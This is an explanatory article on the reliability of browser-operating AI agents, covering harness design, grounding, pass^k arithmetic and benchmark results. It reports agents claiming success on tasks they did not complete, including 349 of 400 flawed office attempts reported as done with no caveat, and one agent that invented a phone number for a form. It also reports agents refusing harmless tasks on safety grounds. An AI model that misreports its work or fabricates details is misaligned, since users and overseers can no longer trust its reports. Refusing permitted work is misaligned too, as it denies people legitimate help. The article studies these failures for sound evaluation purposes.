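# Reliability of AI agents that operate websites: how they fail, how developers debug them, and how to deploy them safely

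## How an AI agent operates a website

A browser agent is an AI model, with supporting software, that carries out a task by operating websites through a browser. A user writes an instruction such as "book parking near the stadium for Saturday", and the agent opens pages, clicks buttons, fills in forms and reports back when it has finished. Most software deals with a website through an application programming interface (API), which the site's owner builds for other programs. A browser agent uses the same pages as a human visitor, so it also works where no API exists. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as examples.

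Agents often succeed, but their success rate varies by task. OpenAI released its first such agent in January 2025. The accompanying report, *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), lists ten successes in ten attempts at making a shopping list in the to-do application Todoist, and three in ten at finding a Seattle townhouse that met a buyer's requirements. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an agent that completes a task on one run may still fail at it on the next, and may report success both times.

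### A short history

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, credits Anthropic with opening the field through a beta program in 2024. OpenAI followed on January 23, 2025 with Operator, a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). That July it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it described as combining Operator's remote browser with a research tool, a command-line terminal and connections to services such as Google Drive. In October it released Atlas, a standalone browser with an agent mode in preview (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI has since withdrawn all three. Its help page for ChatGPT agent now says the product is no longer available (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*), and it scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026 (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic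 work*). Their successor, ChatGPT Work, launched in July 2026 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). It can use a browser inside the desktop app or, on most paid plans, a cloud browser that keeps working after the user closes the computer (OpenAI, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*). Google closed its experimental agent, Project Mariner, in May 2026 and moved many of its features elsewhere (Android Authority, *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears*, 2026). Its current consumer product is auto browse in Chrome, which Dsilva (2026), in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*, announced for paying US subscribers on Android phones. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, a pilot in 2025, now comes with every paid plan. All three companies also offer the underlying tools to developers, and their developer guides explain the mechanism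 in the most detail.

### The loop

A large language model, usually one that accepts images as well as text, chooses what to do. It has no direct connection to the browser. The software around the model, called the harness, shows it the page, carries out its actions and sets its limits. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a harness that receives each request from the model, translates it into a click or keystroke, captures the result and sends it back to the model.

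One turn runs as follows. The harness captures the current page as an image, as text or as both; this is the observation for that step. It sends the observation to the model along with the user's instruction and the history of earlier steps. The model writes some reasoning and then requests an action in a fixed format. In an example from Google's *Computer use*, the user wants a flight to Hawaii, and the model returns a click at x = 450, y = 120 with the stated intent "Click the search box to type the destination." Google's models place clicks on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 units, whatever the size of the window, so the harness has to convert. In a window 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high:

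x = 450 / 1000 × 1440 = 648 pixels from the left

y = 120 / 1000 × 900 = 108 pixels from the top

The harness clicks there, waits for the page to load, takes a new screenshot and starts the next turn. In Google's sample code, it allows up to five seconds for loading and then waits one more second. Anything the site displays later is missing from the screenshot, so the model chooses its next action without seeing it.

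A turn can hold more than one action. Anthropic's models may return a batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which the harness runs in order. If one action fails, the harness skips the rest and reports which ones it skipped, because typing is useless if the click missed the text box. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the browser by writing short programs, which can contain loops and conditions. Steps are therefore a poor unit for comparing agents, since one step can contain many actions. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual page controls, allowed 20 steps per task, but one of its harnesses could carry out up to four actions per step, or 80 per task.

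After each action, the harness returns a result. For a click, Anthropic's guide accepts a bare "OK", which means only that the harness clicked. The agent has to check the next observation to see whether the page responded, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. Too little feedback can also make an agent repeat itself. In *Spider2-V* (2024), a benchmark of data-science work on a desktop computer, agents kept repeating a failed action because the screen had not changed, so the researchers added error messages to the observation.

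The loop normally ends when the model replies in text and requests no further action. Anthropic's sample program treats such a reply as completion of the task and otherwise stops after a set number of turns (ten by default). OpenAI's sample stops with an error at 20 turns. An agent may also pause to hand a login or a decision to the user. A loop with only these rules doesn't check the website to confirm that the task was completed.

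### What the model receives, and how it points

To click a button labeled "Return item", the model must identify that button to the harness. How it does so depends on the kind of observation. Researchers use the term "grounding" for matching an intended action to the right control or position on the page.

When the model receives only a screenshot, it has to read the button's label from the pixels, estimate where the button is, and give a position to click, such as (1012, 436). If the harness shrank the screenshot before sending it, it must scale the coordinates back up before clicking. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktop, phone and web tasks, uses screenshots as its main setting because they are available everywhere, while many applications expose no clean text about their controls.

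Numbered marks, usually called Set-of-Marks, let the model choose an element without estimating its position. The harness finds the clickable elements, draws a numbered label on each, and sends the model the marked screenshot. The model then answers with a number, such as "click 14". In *Spider2-V*, each number also matches an entry in a text table of the elements, so the model can connect the text with the picture. The model cannot choose an element that the harness missed, because that element has no number.

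The harness can also send text from the page, most often the accessibility tree, a description of controls and labels that the browser produces for screen readers. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of general computer tasks, explains that an entry can record an element's type, current state (such as whether a checkbox is checked) and position on the screen. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, every entry has a reference, so the model answers "click ref_27" and the harness looks up the element. The reference still works if an advertisement loads and pushes the button down the page, which would make a pixel position wrong. It expires when the page changes substantially, and the model must then read the page again. The tree often has no useful entries for embedded video, some embedded frames and interfaces that a site draws as a picture.

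Many agents mix these methods. Anthropic's browser tool accepts both references and coordinates, and the guide recommends coordinates where the tree is inadequate. *ComponentBench*'s "AX-tree" condition also includes a screenshot. Agents described as "text-based" in two studies may therefore have received quite different inputs, and the kind of input affects how often an agent succeeds.

### What the page displays and what the site has stored

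None of these observations contains the website's own records. When a shopper presses "Submit return", the browser sends a request to the site's server, the server stores a return in its database, and the page displays a message. The site state is what the server has stored. It usually matches the display, but a page can show a confirmation before the server has accepted the request, or the shopper's session can expire so that the server discards the form. The connection can also drop after the server stores the return, so that the page displays an error. If the shopper then presses the button again, the server stores a second return.

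An agent that relies on what a page displays can declare a task finished when a required change was never made, a failure known as false completion. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered conditions on seven consumer websites to make tasks harder but still possible. Each of six agents that worked from page text had failed more than half of the altered runs it declared finished.

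Anyone who grades agents has the same difficulty. *StressWeb* (2026) disregards the agent's own report and, after every action, runs scripts that check the DOM, the browser's internal model of the page. The DOM is better evidence than the agent's report, but it is still the browser's copy and, like the display, may not match the server's state. A program or second model that checks whether the task was done is called a verifier. OpenAI advises developers to check the saved result before reporting success, and its sample programs contain small verifiers. In one, the agent fills in a form to create a visitor badge for "Mira", and the script then reads the page and raises an error unless the finished badge appears.

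### The trace

The harness can save everything that passes through the loop. The full record of a run is called a trace, and it contains the observations, stated reasoning, actions and results in order. For the flight search above, the entry for the first click would contain the screenshot, the sentence stating the click's purpose, the requested coordinates, and the result, which would be either a new screenshot and the page's address or an error message.

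The reasoning trace is the text a model generates about its observations, beliefs and plans. OpenAI called this an "inner monologue" in 2025 and reported that it improves performance by helping the model evaluate observations and keep track of intermediate steps. However, the trace may not give the true causes of the model's choices. A trace is more useful if it also records what the harness did. For example, if the harness scales coordinates incorrectly, the model's request will look correct but the click will land on the wrong button, and only the position the harness actually clicked will reveal the mistake.

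### Returning a jacket

An agent uses different abilities at different steps of a task. For example, a user might write, "Return the blue jacket from my last order and refund it to my card."

1. The harness opens the shop's order page and sends an observation. The work here is reading. The last order contains a blue jacket and a blue raincoat, and an older order contains another blue jacket.

2. The model writes a plan: open the order, select the jacket, give a reason, choose a refund to the card, submit. Planning includes noticing what is missing. The user gave no reason for the return, and the form may require one, so the model must ask or pick something neutral such as "other".

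3. The model requests a click on "Return item". This is acting, and it depends on grounding, because the jacket and the raincoat have identical buttons one above the other.

4. The return form opens with store credit already selected. The model has to read that default, recall an instruction from several turns ago and change the setting. The form would go through just as smoothly with the wrong choice.

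5. Up to this point, closing the tab would undo everything. Submitting the form would not be so easy to take back, so permission enters here. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes training the model to ask for confirmation before actions that "affect the state of the world", such as a purchase or an email. Google's tool can attach a safety decision to an action, which allows it, requires the user's approval or blocks it. In Claude in Chrome, the default is for a classifier to compare the action with the user's request and block a mismatch, without a question to the user each time. Where the model sends batches, the harness has to apply the check before every single action, since one batch could fill in the form and submit it.

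6. The page displays "Return submitted". Checking means loading the order page again and confirming that the shop now lists the jacket, and only the jacket, as a return with a refund to the card. The agent then tells the user that the return is done. An agent that skipped this step would send the user the same message.

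## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

One successful run shows that an agent can process a return, but a shop that plans to hand over all its returns needs to know how often the agent will succeed. Developers estimate this by running the same tasks repeatedly, and they summarize the results in three ways.

The average success rate is the share of all runs that succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from developers' sessions with a general-purpose agent, reports pass@3. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. According to *Reward Engine* (2026), the leaderboard for Claw-Eval, another agent benchmark, uses pass^3 over three independent trials. Pass@k suits tasks where a person can review several attempts and keep the best. It is a poor measure for shopping tasks, because three attempts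 at a purchase may place three orders.

To estimate pass^k for one task, a developer runs the task n times, counts the c successes, and calculates

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The result is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The developer then averages it over the tasks. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

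Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks ten times, and each succeeds in 70 of the 100 runs. Agent A always solves seven of the tasks and never solves the other three. Its pass^3 is 1 on seven tasks and 0 on three, or 0.70 on average. Agent B solves every task in seven runs out of ten, so on each task its pass^3 is

C(7, 3) / C(10, 3) = 35 / 120 = 0.29

| | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
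| Agent A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Agent B | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.29 |

The shop could give agent A the seven tasks it always solves and keep the other three for its staff. Agent B cannot safely do any task alone, although it would be very useful to someone who could pick the best of three attempts.

Cubing the observed success rate instead of using the formula overestimates pass^3 on average when there are few runs. For agent B, cubing gives 0.34. If an agent's true chance of success is exactly 70% on every run, its true pass^3 is 0.343. Over many samples of ten runs, the formula averages 0.343, while the cube of the observed rate averages 0.386.

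### How errors add up

Probabilities multiply within a run as well. If a task has five steps, the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, and one error ruins the task, then the agent finishes it with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

An agent must get each step right about 99.5% of the time to finish a 20-step task 90% of the time. Tasks are also getting longer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical run in the original OSWorld at roughly 30 actions, whereas the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

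This calculation assumes that each error is final and that errors are independent. Neither assumption holds for real agents. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors has an effective success rate of 90% per step, and it finishes the five-step task 59% of the time. If retries were independent, each with an 80% chance of success, all three tries at a step would fail only 0.8% of the time. But an agent that misreads the page the same way each time still fails 20% of the time after three tries.

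*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of behavior on one task, setting up a meeting poll on the scheduling site Doodle. The model Qwen 3.5 switched to the calendar's month view because paging week by week would take too long, and it finished in 40 turns. Gemini 3 Flash kept sending commands that were malformed in the same way, got the same error in 125 of its 163 turns, and ran out of time.

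Errors also recur from one run to the next. On the office tasks in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), four models each had 29% to 54% of their losses on items they got wrong on every attempt. Such a model is more like agent A than a model with the same average but scattered errors is. Treating its attempts as independent, by raising its average to the power k, therefore underestimates pass^k. The same assumption overestimates how much a retry will help.

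### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1%, that chance falls to 5% at 299 runs, so a developer who has seen about 300 clean runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. After n clean runs, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3 / n. Thirty clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 10%, while a demonstration of ten clean runs is compatible with a failure rate of 26%. If one run fails, the developer needs 473 runs in total, with no second failure, to put the limit at 1%.

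Even an agent that fails in 1% of runs has only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs in a row.

The arithmetic also requires runs that are independent and resemble the agent's later work. Three hundred returns of one jacket at one shop provide little evidence about another shop, or about the same shop after it redesigns its form. Attempts that build on each other do not count as separate trials. *Reward Engine* let agents revise their work over three rounds, and it distinguishes these from Claw-Eval's three independent trials.

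### Tests on live websites

Many benchmarks use copies of websites that researchers host themselves and can reset after each run. On a live site, an agent that completes a shopping task places a real order. *ClawBench* uses live sites but blocks the request from browser to server that would commit the change. Participants listed websites they use regularly and proposed tasks that submit information, such as placing an order, booking an appointment or applying for a job. The researchers kept 153 tasks on 144 sites. For each task, a person first completed the work and identified the final request to block. When an agent attempts the task, monitoring software copies that request and blocks it before it reaches the server, but lets other traffic through. In a check on the 153 human runs, the software blocked the final request every time.

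Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the agent's trace and any captured request with the human run, and returns a pass or a fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had the best score among the eight models in the original study, at 33.3%. Qwen 3.5 followed with 26.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%. Sixty-eight tasks were not solved by any model, and no task was solved by all eight.

There is some reason to doubt the judge's verdicts. It agreed with human reviewers on 93% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's. But the reviewers passed only 13 of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with them 92% of the time. The actual judge passed 10 runs and disagreed with the reviewers on 23, which is the sum of 10 and 13, so no run was passed by both. For Sonnet 4.6, the judge and the reviewers both passed 47 of the same runs, so the leading score is more reliable than the low one.

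An agent can also pass without sending the final request. Across all eight models, the judge passed 215 runs, but the software intercepted a final request in only 111. The rules allow a pass when something blocks the agent at an accepted end point after it has done all the required steps.

The best score has since doubled. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Jiang, Peng, Qian and colleagues, July 2026) reports a score of 68.4% on 152 of the tasks. Its agent also used Sonnet 4.6, but had a library of short written procedures that a model had distilled from recorded browsing. Without the library, the same agent scored 32.9%.

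TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* also has a newer set of 130 tasks, and its leaderboard reports two figures for each entry. In May 2026, the only entry sent the right kind of final request in 48.46% of the tasks. In only 18.46% of the tasks did the request also pass a judge's check of its contents against the instruction. A grocery order sent to the wrong address would count only toward the first figure.

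*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of everyday work. In each of its 77 tasks, an agent researches something on the live web and delivers a usable result, such as a travel plan or a product comparison. In one task, the agent recommends one to three studios to rent. Because there is no list of correct studios, a program recalculates the costs, a model checks each stated rent against the listing the agent cites, and the judge scores each part of the result from 1 to 5. The agent passes a task if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the best result, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). The next two models passed 38 each. With so few tasks, sampling error alone gives the top score a 95% interval of about 43% to 65%.

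Neither benchmark reports pass^k. Zhang and colleagues say the expense of live runs limits repeated trials. Sonnet 4.6 cost them an average of $7.51 per task, so running every task ten times would cost about $11,500 for that model alone. Huang and colleagues count one completed run per task and repeat any run interrupted by a timeout or technical error, so those interruptions do not lower the score. When they reran three agents after 30 days, the ranking by average score stayed the same, but about one in eight task-by-task comparisons between the agents changed.

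The leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web*, an older test on 136 live sites, also lists one run per agent. Its best score is 42.33%, from a 2025 model. The maintainers have paused adding models while they work on measuring reliability. Readers of these leaderboards cannot tell whether an agent is more like A or B.

### Why other browser tests show near-perfect scores

The top models of late 2026 score 98% on Artificial Analysis's 52 office tasks, which they carry out in a browser using only screenshots. This result does not contradict the lower scores above.

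Part of the gap arises because the original ClawBench results predate the current generation of models. The websites also matter. Jiang and colleagues ran the same agent, without its library, on two sets of tasks, and it solved 60.5% of those on self-hosted sites and 32.9% of those in ClawBench. Live sites often try to block automated browsers. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures. Anti-bot systems had blocked the agent in eight of them, and it had got stuck at a login or signup in five.

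Seven more had done the preparatory work but never pressed the final button. The researchers call this hesitation and also report that some agents refused harmless tasks on safety grounds. An agent that pauses to ask before a purchase would also fail in a test with no user to answer. Part of the low score may therefore reflect caution that a user would want.

Scoring rules also make a large difference. The office test gives partial credit for each correct item in a file. If a file has ten items and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently, all ten will be right only 82% of the time. *ClawBench* gives no partial credit. *EverydayBench* has a cutoff for passing. For the same work, Opus 5.5 passes 86% of the tasks at a cutoff of 75%, 55% at the official 85%, and 12% at 95%.

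Finally, a low score may have little to do with operating a browser. The main runs in *EverydayBench* used command-line agents with no browser. In a side experiment on 25 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32% both with a browser it could operate and with web search only. Many of the lost points came from claims that went beyond the cited source, which operating a browser better would not fix. The harness also affects the score. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 22% of the tasks in the Goose harness and 13% in Qwen Code.

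### When the verdict is wrong

All of these measures depend on correct verdicts. Dong and colleagues checked 150 stored traces that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models reviewed each trace, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every trace on which the models disagreed. The audit found 23 wrong verdicts, or 15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded but the checker rejected its work, including one where the agent had correctly listed the five books a task asked for. The other seven tasks were impossible as set up, such as a request for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

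The rate was 21.7% on WebArena, which compares answers and page contents with expected values, and zero on WorkArena, which checks the records stored by the business software it uses. Checking stored records is probably the sounder method, but the WorkArena sample contained only 24 traces. By the arithmetic above, finding no errors in a sample that small is consistent with an error rate of up to 12%. The four reviewers' estimates of the share of wrong verdicts also differed, ranging from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 traces they all judged.

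Errors of this size change comparisons between agents. If the audit's average rates applied to every agent, counting the rejected successes and removing the impossible tasks would raise a score of 60% to about 65.5% and a score of 90% to about 91.5%, which narrows the gap but keeps the order. But error rates can differ between agents, because a checker written for one route to the goal will penalize an agent that often takes another. Suppose two agents score 70% and 72%, and the checker wrongly rejected 16.6% of the first agent's recorded failures and 6.7% of the second's (the two ends of the audit's interval for such errors). The corrected scores would be about 75% and 74%, reversing the order. A two-point difference on an unaudited benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

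Dong and colleagues did not examine passes, so their audit cannot show how often benchmarks count failed work as a success. In one *ClawBench* run, for example, the judge passed an agent that had invented a phone number for a donation form. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed tasks on several benchmarks and found serious problems in some tasks that agents had passed and some they had failed.

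Pass^k is especially sensitive to random checker errors. If a checker rejects 5% of correct runs, a perfect agent will have an average score of 95% but a pass^8 of only 66%. An impossible task distorts pass^k less, because it fails on every run and lowers pass^k and the average score by the same amount. Someone has to read the traces of the failed runs before a developer concludes from a low pass^k that an agent is unreliable.

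## Misreading pages and mishandling controls

To change a page, an agent must read it, choose the right control, point to that control and operate it. On many forms, it must then press a button to apply the change. An agent can fail at any of these steps, and nearly all of these failures can occur in one task from *ComponentBench*. The page shows three small, similar-looking tables labeled Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter the Invoices table to late payments in euros without changing the other two. This takes about five clicks: opening the payment-status list, choosing "Late", opening the currency list, choosing "EUR", and pressing the Apply button for Invoices.

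If the agent misreads the currency filter as already set to EUR, it will skip two clicks and apply the wrong filter, even though every click it makes is correct. GPT-5.4 mini made this kind of mistake on a different task, where it had to put a column of cards in the order shown in a reference panel. It misread the panel, quoted the column's existing order as the target, and spent all 20 steps repeating that the board already matched, without ever trying to move a card.

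An agent can also read everything correctly but operate the wrong control. Setting the payment status under Orders is a grounding error, even if the click landed where the agent aimed. Or it may choose the right control but miss it. In another run, GPT-5 mini had to drag the role "Editor" from one list to another. It aimed 350 pixels down the page, which was the position of "Admin", the row above, so it moved Admin instead. It later moved Editor too but never moved Admin back, so it failed the task.

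Sliders and similar controls require more than a click. GPT-5.4 mini had to drag one server's load meter to 42%. It found the right meter among three at the first step and could drag its bar. But the bar was only about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel changed the value by about one percentage point. The agent kept missing 42%, tried smaller and smaller drags, and ran out of steps at about 28%.

The missing click on Apply is easier to overlook. Once the agent has chosen "Late" and "EUR", the page displays both values and the work looks finished, but the filter has no effect until the agent presses Apply. Settings pages with a Save button have the same problem.

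### What ComponentBench tests

Researchers at Duke University and Amazon built the benchmark to test controls one at a time, because when an agent fails a long task, it is seldom clear which date picker or menu caused the failure. They listed 97 types of page component in 14 families, from plain buttons to code editors, and made 30 tasks for each type, for a total of 2,910. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task descriptions, and Claude Code built a working page for each task, mostly from three popular libraries of web controls. A person then did each task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter recording as a reference. The reference recordings average 2.7 actions and 4.8 seconds.

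A program checks the state of each task after any required Apply or Save. The invoice task passes only if the agent set both filters on the Invoices table, used that table's own Apply button, and left Orders and Payouts unfiltered. An agent that makes the correct choices but never applies them fails. The page's text and code do not reveal the target values, so an agent cannot pass by finding the answer there.

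The researchers tested six general-purpose models on the tasks under four conditions, with a limit of 20 steps. In the first three conditions, the model received either a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a screenshot with numbered marks, or a plain screenshot on which it had to point by coordinates. The fourth used Browser-Use, a separate open-source framework that adds text from the page's DOM and allows several actions per step, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

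| Tasks passed (%) | Pixels alone | Numbered marks | Accessibility tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 87.1 | 89.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3 | 73.5 | 77.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5 | 54.4 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9 | 78.5 | 83.1 | 87.0 |

GPT-5 mini fell from 83.1% with the accessibility tree to 48.9% with pixels alone. The model, tasks and harness were the same, so the 34-point drop comes from the change in the model's input and how it had to point. GPT-5.4 did better with pixels alone than with the tree or numbered marks. The researchers suggest that the marks clutter the picture and make pointing indirect, which is worthwhile only for a model that aims badly without them.

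GPT-5.4's advantage with pixels also depended on the page being uncluttered. Without clutter, it passed 86.1% of tasks with pixels and 81.6% with the tree. With moderate clutter, it passed 72.6% with pixels and 82.3% with the tree. A developer who compared the two methods only on uncluttered test pages would therefore pick the worse one for a cluttered site. Across all the models, moderate clutter lowered the pass rate by 14.3 points with pixels alone and 0.2 points with the tree.

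Each figure in the table comes from a single run per task. To see how much the results would vary, the researchers ran four of the models a second time on 278 tasks. GPT-5 mini, using pixels alone, passed 52.5% of the tasks both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. These changes were concentrated in medium and hard tasks, particularly those involving drags and sliders.

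### The hardest controls

The 15 hardest component types all had pass rates below 60%, averaged over models and conditions. Agents resized table columns correctly in 24.4% of attempts, moved the divider between two panes in 38.3%, and set a slider with two handles in 39.9%. Pass rates were 40.7% for rich text editors and 48.9% for pickers for a range of dates and times. These pickers are laborious for people too, taking 10.5 actions on average, but nine of the 15 types take a person two actions or fewer. Most of those nine involve dragging something to the right place.

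The best kind of observation depends on the control. On advanced editors, Browser-Use averaged 83.6%, compared with 46.4% for pixels alone. On drag-and-drop tasks, Browser-Use scored 29.7%, compared with 57.4% for pixels alone and 72.1% for the accessibility tree. Browser-Use did worst on these tasks because its commands act on page elements and cannot reproduce a real drag.

A program sorted 8,864 failed runs, from five of the models, by their main cause. In 20.2% the agent was working on the right slider or meter but could not set it to the required value, which the program counts as a calibration failure. In 19.9% it lost a temporary state, such as an open menu or a text selection, before it had finished. In 11.6% it did not commit its change with Apply, Save or a confirmation, and in 11.2% it acted on the wrong target. These shares are rough because the program starts from a default cause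 for each component. It labels a failed slider task as a calibration failure, for example, unless the trace shows another cause. GPT-5.4 labeled the failed runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite under a scheme without a calibration category, and attributed 31.6% to wrong targets and 20.0% to missing commits.

More than half of the failed runs ended with the agent repeating an action. This was about equally common whatever caused the failure, so a developer who sees a loop in a trace still has to find out what the agent was stuck on. Screenshot-only agents also fell into retry loops in BreakingWeb, a benchmark of website faults.

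Agents were slower than a person even on the tasks they solved. The fastest combinations of model and observation took about 3.6 or 3.7 times as long. GPT-5 mini with pixels alone took 21.5 times as long, averaging 71.8 seconds compared with 3.3 for the person. GPT-5.4 with pixels alone passed 83.8% of the tasks, but it matched the person's step count or better on only 48.1% of all tasks.

### Office work from screenshots

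Newer models are much better at operating controls. In the 52 office tasks that Artificial Analysis published in December 2026, an agent receives a short brief and edits files in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. It works from screenshots, without an accessibility tree or direct access to the files. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%.

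The firm also examined how seven models lost points. Five of them, including Terra, Sol, Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost none to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of each model's lost points. For the top four models, most of the losses came from two tasks that require following a drawn line. Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50 tasks.

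The firm's own example task shows why a misread value is hard to notice. A spreadsheet lists June spending of 130 on paper, 52 on ink and 18 on tape, and the agent must enter the total, 200, in cell C5. If the agent misread the 52 as 62, it would enter 210 in the correct cell and save the file. The new screenshot would show 210 in C5, as the agent intended, so the agent would see nothing wrong. A stuck slider is easier to notice because an agent that wanted 42% can see that the slider is still at 28%.

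In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points for any reason, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no limitation. Rerunning the task is also a weak check. Many of the point losses recurred on every attempt, so two runs that agree may share the same misreading.

Models make the same kind of mistake outside the browser. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. The questions were developed from ones that at least one model had already failed, so the 73% figure does not measure how often models misread an ordinary web page. The weaker effect of extra reasoning on perception does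 suggest that letting an agent think for longer is a poor remedy for misreading.

Differences in the models and tasks help explain the gap between the office results and the *ComponentBench* scores. *ComponentBench* tested earlier generations of models, and the strongest one it tested with pixels alone, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 65.4% of a separate set of 912 harder tasks. The office test also gave agents more room for error, since most tasks allowed 120 turns, enough to correct a bad click, and many office commands have keyboard shortcuts that require no aiming. The leading models of late 2026 have largely overcome errors of action in this kind of work, but the office scores don't show whether they can also set a meter on a bar 100 pixels wide.

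Even older models often had less trouble finding the right control than following the right procedure. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 failed runs in which GPT-5.4 attempted desktop tasks from screenshots alone. The agent failed to find its way to the right control in 38.7% of the runs and got the procedure wrong in the other 61.3%, for example by taking steps out of order or omitting a confirmation. The audit in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* likewise found that, among genuine failures, errors of planning and checking outnumbered errors of grounding and execution.

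### Page text or screenshots

One remedy for an agent that misreads pictures of numbers is to give it the numbers as text. Artificial Analysis tried a strong version of this by taking away the browser and letting models work on the same files with code. The top models scored two to three points higher, close to full marks, at lower cost. The cost per attempt fell from $0.17 in the browser to $0.087 with code for Terra, and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus 5.5. On a set of longer banking tasks, code was about 80% cheaper for Terra and 90% cheaper for GPT-6 Luna.

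But code tools only help someone who has the files. In the browser, Excel draws much of its interface on a canvas, an area of the page that the site fills in like a picture. An agent therefore cannot read the spreadsheet's cells from the page source and has to rely on the screenshot.

Other pages lack text that an agent needs. Many names in the accessibility tree come from labels that developers write for screen readers, and developers often leave these labels out. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organization, checked the home pages of a million popular websites and found that 34.2% of form inputs had no proper label. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* reports that a year later, the share of home pages with at least one such input had risen from 48.2% to 51%, and that 30.6% had at least one button with no text. Home pages may differ from pages such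 as checkout forms, but *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found a similar gap in a collection of recorded screens of the sort used to train agents. About 43% of the elements that needed a description had none, and among input controls the figure was 73%. Both numbers are upper limits because some of those elements may be decorative.

A wrong label is worse than a missing one, because the agent has no reason to look further. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Merj gave two buttons misleading labels of the kind that screen readers announce. One agent, told to save a document, clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs, though Zecchini warns that a newer model may behave differently. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) includes 225 unplanned conflicts from live websites, in which the page's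 text and its screenshot disagreed. Some pages had a hidden label that did not match the visible words, and others had a clock or ticker that changed after the harness saved the text but before it took the screenshot.

Some sites deliberately scramble their text by storing meaningless characters in the page and using a custom font to display them as digits. The screenshot then shows a price that the text does not contain. *WebFovea* (2026), an agent that works from screenshots, has a tool for checking a value against nearby page text, but the tool replaces each scrambled character with a question mark. On one site, only 3.5% of a line was scrambled, but that was the value the agent needed. The tool also fixed none of the tasks in which the paper examined its use. The paper explains that the model is often confident when it is wrong, so it cannot reliably judge when to check. A harness that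 forced a check on every price or date would not depend on that judgment, but it would still fail where the text is scrambled.

Since text and screenshots fail on different pages, many developers supply both. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) let models choose between accessibility data, screenshots with mouse and keyboard, and code. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% with all three and 62.8% without accessibility data. Without screenshots, it scored about the same as with all three (66.1%) but needed 12% more steps. These differences are much smaller than GPT-5 mini's 34-point drop, partly because the agent could always fall back on code.

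GPT-5.4 used accessibility data for 80% of its calls to the two desktop tools, while Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots, mouse and keyboard for 94%. Both scored higher than they did with a rival interface, so a harness need not limit every model to the same method. In one run, the accessibility data omitted a value that the agent had just entered. The agent took a screenshot, which showed the value, and continued using the accessibility tools.

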